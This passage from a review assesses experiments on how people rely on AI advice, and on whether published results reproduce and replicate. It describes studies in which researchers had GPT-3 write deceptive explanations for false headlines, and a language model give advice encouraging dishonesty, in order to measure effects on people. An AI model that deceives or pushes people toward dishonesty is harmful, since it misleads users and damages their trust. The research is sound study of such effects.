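| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because of how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted questions that people could not answer from memory, so they piloted 32 on 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. Most people would therefore have chosen the wrong answer without any help. The 78.2% rate of agreement with wrong answers is overreliance in the usual sense, but the pilot suggests that Theta's answer accounts for less than 30 percentage points of it.

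Differences between the rows are more informative, because the questions were the same. Averaged over answers with and without sources, explanations raised agreement with right answers by about 9 points (95% interval roughly 4 to 14) and with wrong answers by about 7 points (2 to 11). Explanations increased deference without clearly helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but their analysis directly supports only the increase for right answers. Their "main effect" of explanations is the effect on right answers without sources (p = .002), and they report no separate test for wrong answers. Agreement with wrong answers without sources rose by 4.6 points, with an interval of about -2 to 11, so the evidence that explanations increase overreliance depends on combining answers with and without sources.

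Sources worked better. They lowered agreement with wrong answers by about 8 points on average (3 to 13) and may have raised agreement with right answers by about 4 (-1 to 9), though the second effect was not significant. The two effects differed significantly in a regression test (p = .002), which is the kind of evidence needed to support a claim about appropriate reliance.

The reason sources helped is less clear. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but opened none. But participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with. The researchers had also checked that the links were real and relevant. Worse sources might not help, and could make a wrong answer look more credible.

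The result on contradictions is less certain. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes and then gave population figures that put Brazil's share at about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = .002). The researchers preregistered this comparison but did not vary the contradictions. Each wrong answer had only one explanation, so the three with contradictory explanations may simply have been easier to reject. A better experiment would include a consistent and a contradictory explanation for every question.

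Kim and colleagues also state that people relied on wrong answers less when the explanation was contradictory than when there was no explanation. But the rate without explanations was only 3.5 points higher, at 73.2%, and that gap could easily be due to chance.

The plan was otherwise careful. The researchers used a power analysis of pilot data to set a minimum of 300 participants, recruited 320 and excluded 12 under preregistered rules. Every participant saw every kind of answer, so the exclusions could not make one group more attentive than another. The researchers were much less specific in their hypothesis, predicting that the features would affect each of the eight outcomes, including reliance, confidence and time spent, but not in which direction. Almost any significant result would have fitted it. The preregistration therefore guards against choosing a statistical model to suit the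 results, but it doesn't show that the researchers had predicted the pattern they found.

These results also concern hard questions whose answers people could check only by following the links. Explanations may have a larger effect when they make checking easier, as Vasconcelos and colleagues found in experiments with mazes.

### Explanations that argue for a falsehood

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied how much an argument for a wrong answer adds to the effect of the answer itself. They used GPT-3, an early language model, to explain why each of a set of news headlines was true and why it was false. They then selected the explanations that scored best on relevance and checked their accuracy and logic by hand.

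The experiment had a sequential design. Participants recruited through Prolific rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system told them whether the statement was true or false, and they could revise their answer. One group saw only this label, while another also saw an explanation. Each group received both honest and deceptive feedback, but the method description doesn't give the number of deceptive trials per person. The only attention check came before the task.

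The abstract reports 11,780 observations from 589 participants, who each rated 20 headlines. Another 610 people judged trivia statements, but their results appear only in the appendix, so the abstract's results cover only about half of the people tested. The article gives inconsistent totals. One passage gives 23,840 observations from 589 participants, which would be about 40 each, while the analysis section gives 23,980 for headlines and trivia together. The description of the public code release, MIT Media Lab's *mitmedialab/deceptive-AI*, gives 23,840 observations from 1,192 participants. That is only seven fewer people than the 1,199 in the two groups combined, so the discrepancy hardly affects the results.

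The main analysis was a preregistered regression, and readers can easily misinterpret its coefficients. Danry and colleagues report that deceptive explanations lowered belief in true headlines by 0.72 points more than deceptive labels alone. But 0.72 is the coefficient of a three-way interaction, which measures how far the effect on true headlines differs from the effect on false ones. To get the effect on true headlines, one has to add every coefficient that involves explanations:

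-0.07 + 0.22 + 0.32 - 0.72 = -0.25

For false headlines, the sum is -0.07 + 0.32 = 0.25. The next table gives the effects on the five-point scale for both kinds of statement, calculated the same way.

| Change in belief | False headlines | True headlines | False trivia | True trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label instead of right label, no explanation | +0.71 | -1.01 | +1.19 | -1.38 |
| Adding an explanation to a wrong label | +0.25 | -0.25 | -0.01 | -0.18 |
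| Adding an explanation to a right label | -0.07 | +0.15 | -0.02 | +0.09 |

The label caused most of the shift in belief in the wrong direction. Adding a deceptive explanation moved belief in headlines a further quarter of a point the same way, about a quarter to a third of the label's effect, but had no additional effect on belief in false trivia.

The coefficient for the extra effect of an explanation when the feedback is deceptive was 0.32 for false headlines (0.08 to 0.56) and 0.01 for false trivia (-0.28 to 0.30). Only the first interval excludes zero, but the difference between the two estimates is 0.31, with an interval of about -0.07 to 0.69, which includes zero. These results therefore don't establish that explanations mislead people about news but not about trivia. The effect might be the same in both domains, at around 0.2.

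The claim in the article's title, that deceptive explanations change beliefs more than honest ones, has weaker support. The authors say they did not preregister this comparison. They measured how far people moved from their first rating, in either direction, and found that deceptive explanations moved them 0.40 points further than honest ones on true headlines and 0.29 points further on false ones. The appendix instead labels these two numbers as results for trivia and for headlines.

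The gap could also have a simpler cause. Suppose someone rates a true headline 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. An honest explanation can raise that rating by at most one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by up to three. Anyone whose first rating is on the correct side of the scale has more room to move away from the right answer than toward it. A larger gap with explanations than with labels alone would be needed to show that the text of the deceptive explanations was more persuasive.

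Danry and colleagues also found that belief in false headlines rose 0.35 points less (0.08 to 0.62) when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid. This result has the same weakness as the one on contradictions in Theta's answers. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were for different headlines. For trivia, the difference was 0.13 points and not significant.

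### When the advice appears

Kokje et al. varied both the timing and content of advice. In three face-matching experiments preregistered on the OSF, participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI gave a verdict and, in some conditions, a similarity rating such as 25%, which is a very simple explanation. Earlier studies had found that such ratings did not reduce overreliance when shown with the task. Kokje et al. tested whether the ratings would work better if people had to ask for them.

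People who asked for similarity ratings followed the advice less than people who saw the ratings from the start, which reduced overreliance. But the ratings were no more helpful overall than a plain verdict. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between advice shown at once and advice shown later or on request in any of the three experiments. In the experiment where people could request a plain verdict, they followed the AI more when they had asked for one. They chose when to ask, probably on the pairs they found hardest, so this doesn't show that asking made them more compliant.

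That first experiment had 80 participants, who each judged 160 pairs. The AI was right on 92.5% of them, which leaves 12 wrong verdicts per person, six in each condition.

The attention checks in this study may have lowered its measured overreliance. Each block of 40 pairs included a check that showed a man's face next to a woman's, with an AI verdict that they matched. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more checks. Someone who copied every verdict would fail them all and be excluded, even though the study was meant to measure whether people copy wrong verdicts. The comparison between conditions is less affected because each participant saw both. A check unrelated to the advice, such as an instruction to press a certain key, would avoid this problem.

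### What makes a result informative

| | Cecil and colleagues, 2a to 2c | Kim and colleagues | Danry and colleagues, headlines | Kokje et al., first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | judge 16 résumés | answer 8 factual questions | rate 20 headlines | match 160 pairs of faces |
| Design | concurrent | concurrent | sequential | advice at once or on request |
| Explanation | heatmap or bar chart | paragraph, sources or both | paragraph | none (similarity ratings came in a later experiment) |
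| People analysed | 328, 143 and 320 | 308 | 589 | 80 |
| Wrong-advice trials per person | 4 | 4, one for each combination | not stated | 12 |
| Advice without explanation, for comparison | separate group | same people | separate group | not applicable |
| Answers without advice | control group | pilot of 50 people | first ratings | no separate group |
| Effect of explanations on wrong advice | tested directly | not tested separately | sum of several coefficients | not applicable |

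An experiment on overreliance should have a planned test of what explanations do when the advice is wrong. Whether a regression coefficient provides that test can depend on the choice of reference case. Cecil and colleagues' hiring study and Kim and colleagues' chatbot study fitted similar regressions, but the first used wrong advice as the reference case and the second used right answers. As a result, only the hiring study's coefficient for explanations measures their effect on overreliance. Researchers can plan to report the effects for both right and wrong advice from the same data, with an interval for each.

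It is just as important to include a group that sees the AI's advice without an explanation. In experiment 2a, people made the right decision 70.6% of the time in the control group, 73.7% with the AI's advice alone, and 74.4% with heatmaps. The heatmap group did significantly better than the control group, but nearly all of the gain came from the advice. Comparing only those two groups would have made the heatmaps look responsible for it.

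The number of wrong-advice trials is harder to choose. If each person sees only four, one for each kind of explanation, the experiment needs many participants to produce a useful average. Researchers can add wrong-advice trials by making the AI less accurate, as Kim et al. did with an assistant that was right half the time, but few people would keep using such an assistant. Kokje et al. cite evidence that people rely less on a system that makes more mistakes, even when nobody tells them how accurate it is. A more realistic accuracy requires a longer task. At 92.5% accuracy, participants need 160 trials to see 12 wrong verdicts, and they may get tired or bored.

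Researchers should also state in advance the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Power analyses usually start from the effect researchers expect instead. Cecil and colleagues based theirs on effects from a related study, and Kim and colleagues used pilot data. Stating the smallest effect of interest makes a null result easier to interpret. Suppose an employer would introduce explanations if they cut overreliance by at least 5 points. The three hiring experiments together are consistent with anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 3, so they don't show whether the employer should introduce them. If the employer needed a fall of 10 points to justify the cost, the same data would be enough to reject these explanations.

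## Can published results be recomputed from the original data?

An employer who decides against using AI explanations because of a published estimate assumes that the researchers calculated it correctly. A computational reproduction checks this by rerunning the analysis on the original data. It costs far less than a new experiment and can catch errors such as a mislabelled group, but outsiders can do it only if the researchers share enough material.

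### What researchers need to share

| Material | What it lets others do |
|---|---|
| One row per trial, with the item, the advice, the person's answers and the correct answer | calculate any of the usual measures and allow for differences between items |
| Analysis code | see how the researchers got from the rows to the published numbers |
| Exclusion records for everyone who started | check whether one group lost more people, and try other exclusion rules |
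| The items, such as the reviews or résumés | judge how hard they were and use them again |
| The exact advice and explanations | confirm which advice was wrong and look for flaws in the explanations |

Participants' averages are a poor substitute for trial-level data. Suppose everyone in an experiment sees eight reviews with wrong advice, and highlighting words lowers average overreliance by 5 points. Overreliance could have fallen by 5 points on every review, which would suggest that highlighting helps generally. It could also have fallen by 40 points on one review and stayed the same on the other seven, which would suggest that something about that review was unusual. The participants' averages could look the same in both cases.

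Averages of overreliance also hide people's first answers, which anyone calculating relative self-reliance would need.

*Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility* notes that poor documentation and formatting can make shared data unusable. In a reliance experiment, even a complete dataset would be hard to interpret if a column called "correct" could refer to the advice, the first answer or the final answer.

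### Recomputing a study of algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In Study 3b, participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk predicted where US states ranked, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. They saw five facts about each state, such as its number of major airports. A statistical model that used the same facts was off by an average of 4.3 ranks, compared with 8.3 for the participants.

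The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group made ten practice forecasts and saw the right answer after each. Another saw the model's forecasts with the right answers, and a third made forecasts and saw the model's as well. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own next forecast or on the model's. A perfect forecast earned $1, and each rank of error cost 15 cents.

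Each person made this choice once, before seeing the model's forecast. The study therefore measures people's willingness to defer to a model and has no trials with wrong advice.

| Group | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 145 of 267 | 54.3% |
| Made own forecasts | 157 of 261 | 60.2% |
| Saw the model's forecasts | 111 of 253 | 43.9% |
| Made own forecasts and saw the model's | 106 of 255 | 41.6% |

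Jason Collins, a behavioural economist, recomputed these results in *Reproducing the original findings*. He downloaded the data and the original code, then translated the code into another programming language with minor fixes. He first counted the participants and found 1,440, as the article implied. Of these, 217 had failed a check on whether they read instructions, 187 had stopped before the choice, and 1,036 had made the choice.

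Of the 528 people who had not seen the model perform, 302 (57%) chose it, compared with 217 of the 508 who had (43%). The gap is 14 points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 21. Overall, 519 of the 1,036 chose the model, so if seeing it perform made no difference, about 264.5 of the 528 would have done so. The actual count was 37.5 higher. The chi-squared test squares this gap and divides it by the expected count in each of the four cells:

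37.5² × (1/264.5 + 1/263.5 + 1/254.5 + 1/253.5) ≈ 21.7

A value that large would occur by chance about three times in a million. Collins also matched the article's figures on how well the model and the participants forecast.

Readers can use these counts to check results that Collins did not rerun. In a footnote, Dietvorst and colleagues report a chi-squared of 16.83 for the comparison between people who saw both sets of forecasts and people who had not seen the model perform. Recomputing it from the counts of 106 out of 255 and 302 out of 528 gives the same value.

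Readers can also estimate how much uneven dropout might have affected the result. The two groups that saw the model perform ended with 20 fewer people than the other two. If all four groups started at the same size and the 20 missing people would all have chosen the model, its share among people who had seen it perform would rise only from 43% to 45%, so an imbalance of that size would explain little of the gap.

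Readers cannot learn from a data file about studies that are missing from it. Dietvorst and colleagues disclosed that they ran Study 3b, a larger direct replication of Study 3a, because they had seen weaker results in similar studies before Study 3a. They set Study 3b's target of 1,000 participants in advance. Recomputing their results cannot show whether later teams found the same effect in new participants.

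Collins also ran statcheck, a program that tests whether the statistics reported in an article are consistent with one another. It could not process the PDF but found no apparent inconsistencies in the web version. Statcheck doesn't use the original data, so it would not detect that researchers had run a test on the wrong rows.

### Advice that encourages dishonesty

The Institute for Replication, a network that checks published social science, has examined an experiment from *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether advice from a language model makes people dishonest. Participants reported the outcomes of die rolls, which they could misreport. Some first read advice from an AI or a person that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty.

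Advice that encouraged dishonesty increased dishonest behaviour by about 15% compared with no advice. Advice that encouraged honesty had no significant effect, and telling people whether the advice came from an AI or a person did not change their behaviour.

Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, repeated the analysis for the Institute with the original data and procedures. They confirmed the direction, size and statistical significance of every main estimate. They then tried alternative statistical specifications and methods, and the significance of the results remained stable.

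This makes it unlikely that the effect of dishonest advice came from a coding mistake or from the choice of one convenient statistical model. It gives weaker support to the claim that disclosing the source makes no difference, because an experiment too small to detect a modest effect can give a non-significant result under every reasonable specification.

### How often does recomputation work?

*Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024), from the Institute's larger project, reports checks of 110 papers from 12 leading economics and political science outlets. Over 85% were fully reproducible, but about 25% had coding errors, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages. Some papers had large numbers of duplicated observations or a mislabelled main treatment. A paper can be reproducible despite such errors because faulty code gives the same wrong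 number every time someone runs it.

The teams also ran 5,511 re-analyses to test robustness. About 70% gave an effect in the same direction that was still significant at the 5% level. The rate was 64% when they changed the sample and only 45% when they changed the outcome measure. The 45% rate is a concern for research on reliance, which uses many outcome measures, though changing the measure can amount to asking a different question.

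The 85% figure may not apply to experiments on AI advice, because nine of the 12 outlets run their own reproducibility checks and the project covered only papers published since 2022. But a short online experiment usually produces simpler data than an economic study that combines several government datasets, so its results should be easier to recompute if the researchers share everything.

Results from a broader sample are less encouraging. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, including psychology journals. Data were available for only 144 of the papers (24.0%). For 38 others, the team obtained the sources used to build the datasets.

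The team assessed 143 papers. It reproduced 53.6% precisely and 73.5% at least approximately, meaning within 15% of the original effect or within 0.05 of the original p-value. Measured against all 600 papers, the approximate success rate is only 17.5%. The accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly from those in the published abstract, shows how much the available material mattered:

| Available material | At least approximately reproduced (95% interval) | Precisely reproduced |
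|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 88.1% (81.4% to 94.6%) | 75.0% |
| Data only | 72.9% (54.8% to 89.4%) | 43.2% |
| Sources from which to rebuild the data | 38.1% (24.2% to 52.4%) | 11.0% |

Careful researchers may be more likely to share their code, so the code may not account for the whole difference. But it helps when an article describes its analysis vaguely, because without it an analyst has to guess what the researchers did, and a wrong guess looks like a failed reproduction. Miske and colleagues therefore warn that a failure doesn't prove a finding wrong. According to *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges*, a failure shows at least that the researchers did not document their calculation well enough.

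Original data become harder to recover as publications age. For *Estimating the reproducibility of social learning research published between 1955 and 2018*, Minocher, Atmaca and colleagues (2021) searched online and asked authors for the data behind 560 publications, and recovered them for 30%. The chance of recovery halved with every six years since publication, or up to nine years for experiments on people. When the team could recover and use the data, the results matched the published ones an estimated 96% of the time. Missing data therefore seem to be a bigger obstacle than calculation errors.

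### Sharing in human-computer interaction

Reported rates of data and code sharing in HCI are low, though the figures are patchy and some are old. *Using current research information systems to investigate data acquisition and data sharing* (2021) found that 30 of the human interaction studies in a sample of computer science articles, or 75%, did not make their data available. With only about 40 such studies, the 95% interval is roughly 60% to 86%. *Revibing Code from Papers* (2026) cites research in which only 2% to 3.5% of authors at CHI shared their code as open source.

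*Towards Sustainable Research Data Management in Human-Computer Interaction* (2023) searched CHI papers for terms such as "osf.io", "github.com" and "source code". The share of papers containing at least one term rose from 12% (66 of 545) in 2016 to 20% (144 of 703) in 2019. The measure is crude because the list also included "GDPR", the European privacy law, so a paper could count without sharing anything.

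Researchers who study AI systems share far more. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), the proportion of papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. AI researchers can often use public datasets, whereas researchers who run experiments on people have to protect participants' privacy. Privacy is a good reason to withhold interview recordings, but a weaker reason to withhold yes-or-no answers about hotel reviews once researchers have removed identifying details.

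Incentives probably matter more. Five of the 18 early-career researchers interviewed for *Embracing Transparency* said that conference reviewers had not asked them for code, data or protocols. Another did not want to share data before a paper was accepted, which would prevent reviewers from checking the results. The Association for Computing Machinery, which runs CHI, offers badges for papers whose materials are available or whose results have been reproduced, but *Revibing Code from Papers* reports that HCI has not adopted them. It also says that researchers are often reluctant to release code because they would have to clean, document and maintain it.

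Journal rules on data sharing seem to make data more available. In the study by Miske and colleagues, data were available for 16.0% of papers in journals without such rules and for 66% to 100% of papers in journals with them, depending on the rule. But fields where researchers already share data more often may also be more likely to adopt these rules, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the rules would increase sharing in HCI.

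### What articles leave out

Some information is missing from the articles themselves. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 user studies and found inadequate descriptions of the tasks, tasks without a realistic context and too little testing with intended users. They recommend that researchers report how much participants know about the subject, AI and data analysis.

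These details can help explain why studies disagree. Ziadeh and Knoche note that some studies find that people accept AI recommendations over their own judgement, while others find little or no sign of this. If one study tested doctors and another tested students, the difference in expertise could explain the conflicting results, but readers can only consider that if both articles describe their participants.

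Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* that researchers often use explainability, interpretability, understandability and transparency interchangeably, so a column of "transparency" ratings is hard to interpret without the exact questionnaire wording. When an article gives conflicting totals, as Danry and colleagues' does, counting rows in the trial-level data is the surest way to settle which is right.

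### When the model has changed or gone

Companies can also change or retire the commercial language models used in experiments. OpenAI has since retired the original versions of GPT-3, which Danry and colleagues used. Outsiders can still recompute the statistics if the researchers saved what each participant saw. If the researchers saved only the model's name and the prompts, nobody can confirm which advice was wrong or whether an explanation contradicted itself.

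Generating the advice again with a newer model would change the experiment. Suppose the old model was wrong on eight of 24 questions and the new one is wrong on one. Each participant would then have one wrong-advice trial instead of eight, and the measure of overreliance would be almost useless. Even an unchanged model can give a different answer to the same prompt, because these systems usually generate text partly at random.

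When an experiment uses fixed advice, archived outputs let other researchers repeat it without the model that wrote them. Kim and colleagues' fictional assistant, Theta, gave prepared answers, so another team could show the same text to new participants. The archive should also include the model version, date, prompts and settings, along with any outputs the researchers rejected. Danry and colleagues, for example, picked the explanations that scored best on relevance, and readers can't judge how typical those were without seeing the rest.

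An archive is less useful when participants chat with the model, since each person's questions lead to different answers. Other researchers can recompute the results from the transcripts, but they need the model itself if new participants are to ask their own questions. Leib and colleagues used GPT-J, which anyone can download, and described it in an online appendix. A team that keeps a copy of such a model and its settings doesn't depend on a company to keep it available, although the model may be weaker than the commercial assistants people use at work.

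## Do findings on following AI advice hold up when the experiment is repeated?

Other researchers can use archived materials to repeat an experiment with new participants. They then have to decide whether the new result agrees with the old one, and reasonable criteria can lead to different conclusions from the same data.

In Study 3b by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen a model perform were 14 percentage points less likely to choose it over their own forecast than people who had not. The table shows three invented replications of that study, each with participants split evenly between the two groups.

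| Invented replication | Drop in choosing the model (95% interval) | Significant in the same direction? | Consistent with a 14-point drop? | Rules out a drop of 5 points or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 10 points (-10 to 30) | no | yes | no |
| 2,000 people | 5 points (1 to 9) | yes | no | no |
| 4,000 people | 1 point (-2 to 4) | no | no | yes |

Researchers most often judge a replication by whether it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. The experiment with 100 people failed by that criterion, but it was too small to provide much evidence either way. The experiment with 2,000 people succeeded even though its effect was about a third of the original. Comparing effect sizes shows how much the effect shrank, but a very small replication will be consistent with almost any original result.

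The last column, where researchers must name the smallest effect worth caring about, matters most to someone deciding whether to act on a finding. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* is a preregistered test of whether people discount ethical advice because an AI wrote it. It set this smallest effect at a 5% change in the probability of preferring the AI's advice, from a baseline of 60%.

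Some teams use several criteria to judge whether a finding replicated. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* used statistical significance and three others. The small telescopes approach tests whether the effect is so small that the original study could hardly have detected it. The Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The third criterion pools the original results with the new ones, which favors the original claim because it reuses the evidence being tested.

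### How often do findings in social science replicate?

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) provides the best general baseline. In it, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues repeated tests of 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Counting each paper once, 49.3% replicated (95% interval 43.8% to 54.7%), meaning that the new result was significant and showed the same pattern. Another 40.4% showed no significant effect, and 9.7% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Across 13 criteria for replication, the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, and the highest figure came from pooling old and new data.

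The effects also shrank, with the median correlation, *r*, falling from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. When two equal groups make a yes-or-no choice that splits about evenly overall, *r* is the difference between the shares of each group that say yes, so this is like a gap of 25 percentage points shrinking to 10.

The effects were bound to shrink somewhat because the project replicated only positive results, and a study that overestimates an effect is more likely to get a positive result than one that underestimates it. A replication can also miss a real effect that is smaller than the original estimate. The project's median power to detect the original effect was 99.6%, but its power to detect an effect less than half that size was lower.

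*Replication report resources*, a set of course notes, gives power figures for a planned replication of Study 3b. With 250 people in each of the four groups, the replication would have 99% power if the original 14-point drop is right. If the true drop is 6 points, roughly what the median shrinkage would leave, power is a little under 50%, so the replication would be slightly more likely to miss the effect than detect it.

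A replication rate of about half doesn't mean that half of the published claims are false. The rate also may not apply directly to experiments on AI advice. Tyner and colleagues started replications for 198 of 1,500 eligible papers, depending on what was feasible and who was available, and psychology was overrepresented. Still, if nobody has tried to repeat a finding, about one half is a better starting guess for its chance of replicating than the near certainty that a small p-value seems to justify.

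### Do people avoid algorithms after seeing them err?

Jung and Seiter repeated Study 3b in 2021 with 1,840 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, the platform used in the original, and kept its procedure and data sources. *Replication report resources* calls theirs the only published replication of the study and describes the gap they found between groups as similar to the original 14 points. Jung and Seiter also added conditions, and found that aversion to the model fell when participants worked under time pressure, but not when they were paid simply to do their best or could choose which data the model used.

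The replication is good evidence for the original claim, since a different team found an effect of similar size in new participants. But the evidence is narrow, because both teams asked people on the same platform to rank US states by number of airline passengers, so an oddity of that task would have affected both results.

Later experiments have failed to find algorithm aversion, but they tested other claims. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, asked participants to play the manager of a flood-protection organisation and forecast a river's level over ten rounds. In each round, participants made a forecast, saw advice, revised their forecast and then learned the true level. Everyone saw the same advice, but 42 people believed it came from an algorithm and 45 believed it came from a human expert. The advice was good in every round except the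 first, when it was badly wrong and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting money.

Study 3b's main result compares people who had seen a model perform with people who had not. The flood experiment can't make that comparison because everyone in it saw the bad forecast. It does test the explanation Dietvorst and colleagues gave, that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. If that explanation is right, the weight of advice should have fallen further in the algorithm group after the first round.

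The change in weight differed between the groups by only 0.01, but the reported standard error implies a 95% interval of about -0.27 to 0.28. When the analysis controlled for people's initial expectations, the difference was -0.08 (-0.34 to 0.19). The average weight in the experiment was 0.36, so these intervals include anything from a large drop in the algorithm's influence to a large increase. Leffrang and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have found a difference.

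They did find that people's use of the algorithm's advice recovered faster than their use of the expert's. Between the second and tenth rounds, the weight people gave the algorithm's advice rose by 0.28 more (interval -0.02 to 0.57), which is significant only at the lenient 10% level. Controlling for expectations raised the estimate to 0.32 (0.01 to 0.62). The article mentions no preregistration, so readers can't tell which of the two analyses the researchers would have chosen in advance.

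Another problem is that the formula for the weight ignores whether people revise their forecasts toward the advice or away from it. Someone who guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and drops to 35 gets a weight of 0.25, the same as someone who moves to 45.

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, ran a larger, preregistered experiment at the University of Cyprus with 349 participants from the UK. Participants judged whether answers to five economics questions were correct. Three of the answers were right and two were wrong. Depending on the group, the instructions attributed the answers to economists, to AI chatbots or to nobody. The experiment tests whether people mark an answer down because of its stated source. It also doesn't test the claim about seeing errors, because participants saw the correct answers only after making all their judgements.

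Antoniou predicted that people would be averse to AI advice on questions that call for judgement. The 67 people who believed that economists had answered and the 68 who believed that chatbots had did not differ significantly (p = .418). The study therefore did not find aversion, but this does not show that there is none.

For questions with a clear mathematical answer, Antoniou preregistered an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore. The result passed, but with a wide margin for what counted as negligible: up to 1.5 points on a score equal to the number of answers a person marked correct minus the number marked incorrect. Changing one answer from incorrect to correct moves this score by two, so the margin corresponds to 0.75 answers out of five, or 15 percentage points per answer. A gap as large as the one in Study 3b would have fallen within that margin.

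Other studies also give mixed evidence that people are averse to advice merely because it is labelled as AI. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to evaluate AI advice than human advice in both experiments, but they agreed with it less only on the difficult trials of the second. In *Understanding algorithm aversion*, Prahl and Van Swol did not replicate the finding that people generally use human advice more than automated advice.

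### Do people give algorithms more weight than people?

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the opposite of aversion. Their participants made numerical estimates in a sequential design. In the main experiments, everyone saw the same number, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from one or more people. Both labels could be truthful because the algorithm averaged many people's estimates.

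The intervals below are calculated from the reported test statistics. The last row differs from the others because participants also learned from the descriptions that the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates and that the human adviser was one person.

| Task | People | Weight, algorithm label | Weight, human label | Difference (95% interval) | Preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.25) | no |
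| Forecast the chart rank of ten songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.16 (0.10 to 0.22) | yes |
| Predict whom a stranger would find attractive | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.19) | yes |
| Same photograph, new participants | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) | yes |
| Visual estimate, with the source described in detail | 671 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.15) | not stated |

The effect is consistent in direction and fairly consistent in size. Expectations in the field probably didn't produce it. When 119 researchers predicted the result of the attraction experiment, they expected people to give the human advice 0.14 more weight on average, but participants gave it 0.12 less.

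We can learn little about overreliance from these results, however. In the photograph task the advice was 163 pounds and the true weight was 164, so following it more closely made people more accurate. An experiment without bad advice can't show whether people would give a bad forecast extra weight because an algorithm made it.

The second photograph experiment comes close to a direct replication, and it produced the same difference of 0.15. But the same team ran it, and a direct replication by an independent team is hard to find. Other experiments give some conceptual support. Averaged over the ten rounds of the flood experiment, people gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.40 and the expert's 0.31, although the sample was small. *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, a 2025 conference abstract, notes that most sequential experiments find either appreciation or no difference.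 It also reports a preregistered experiment designed to give aversion the best chance to appear, which found appreciation again.

### How aversion and appreciation can both be real

Suppose someone gives an algorithm's forecasts a weight of 0.45 and another person's forecasts a weight of 0.30. By the measure in the table, they appreciate algorithms. If they must stake their bonus on either their own forecast or the algorithm's, they may well choose their own and appear averse, because they give slightly more weight to their own judgement. If they then see the algorithm make a bad mistake, the weight they give it might fall to 0.35. That drop is aversion as Dietvorst and colleagues define it, even though the algorithm still influences them more than the other person does.

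Two features of the experiments therefore matter, namely whether people choose a forecaster or weigh advice, and whether they have seen the algorithm's errors.

| | Before seeing the algorithm perform | After seeing it perform |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between one's own forecast and the algorithm's | 57% choose the algorithm in Study 3b; 66% in a similar test by Logg and colleagues | 43% choose it in Study 3b |
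| Weigh the same advice from an algorithm or from people | more weight on the algorithm (Logg and colleagues) | no clear difference right after an error (Leffrang and colleagues) |

Most of the apparent conflict disappears when the results are separated by experimental condition. Logg and colleagues regard their findings as consistent with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants were also willing to use the algorithm before they saw it perform. Logg's team complains that other researchers cite *Algorithm Aversion* as if it showed a general dislike of algorithms.

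A preregistered experiment with 403 people also tested whether the alternative to the algorithm matters. Participants did the airline-passenger task, borrowed from an earlier study, and chose whose estimate would decide their bonus. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of participants when the alternative was another participant's estimate, but by only 66% when it was their own. People's confidence in their own judgement therefore accounts for some of what looks like distrust of algorithms.

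That 66% (95% interval 59% to 73%) is also higher than the 54% (48% to 60%) in Study 3b's control group, who faced nearly the same choice. The share of people who choose an algorithm can evidently differ between samples even when the task doesn't change. Comparing randomly assigned groups within one experiment is therefore safer than comparing percentages across experiments.

The bottom-right cell remains the weakest. The abstract on advice taking suggests that appreciation can survive when people know that the algorithm is good but imperfect. If that holds up, aversion may depend largely on having to give up one's own forecast completely. *Not So Averse After All* begins to test this by replacing the instrument that requires people to do so. A more direct test would use one experiment to randomly assign people to see errors or not, and to choose one forecast or weigh both. Comparing separate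 studies can't answer this question, because they also differ in their tasks, payments and participants.

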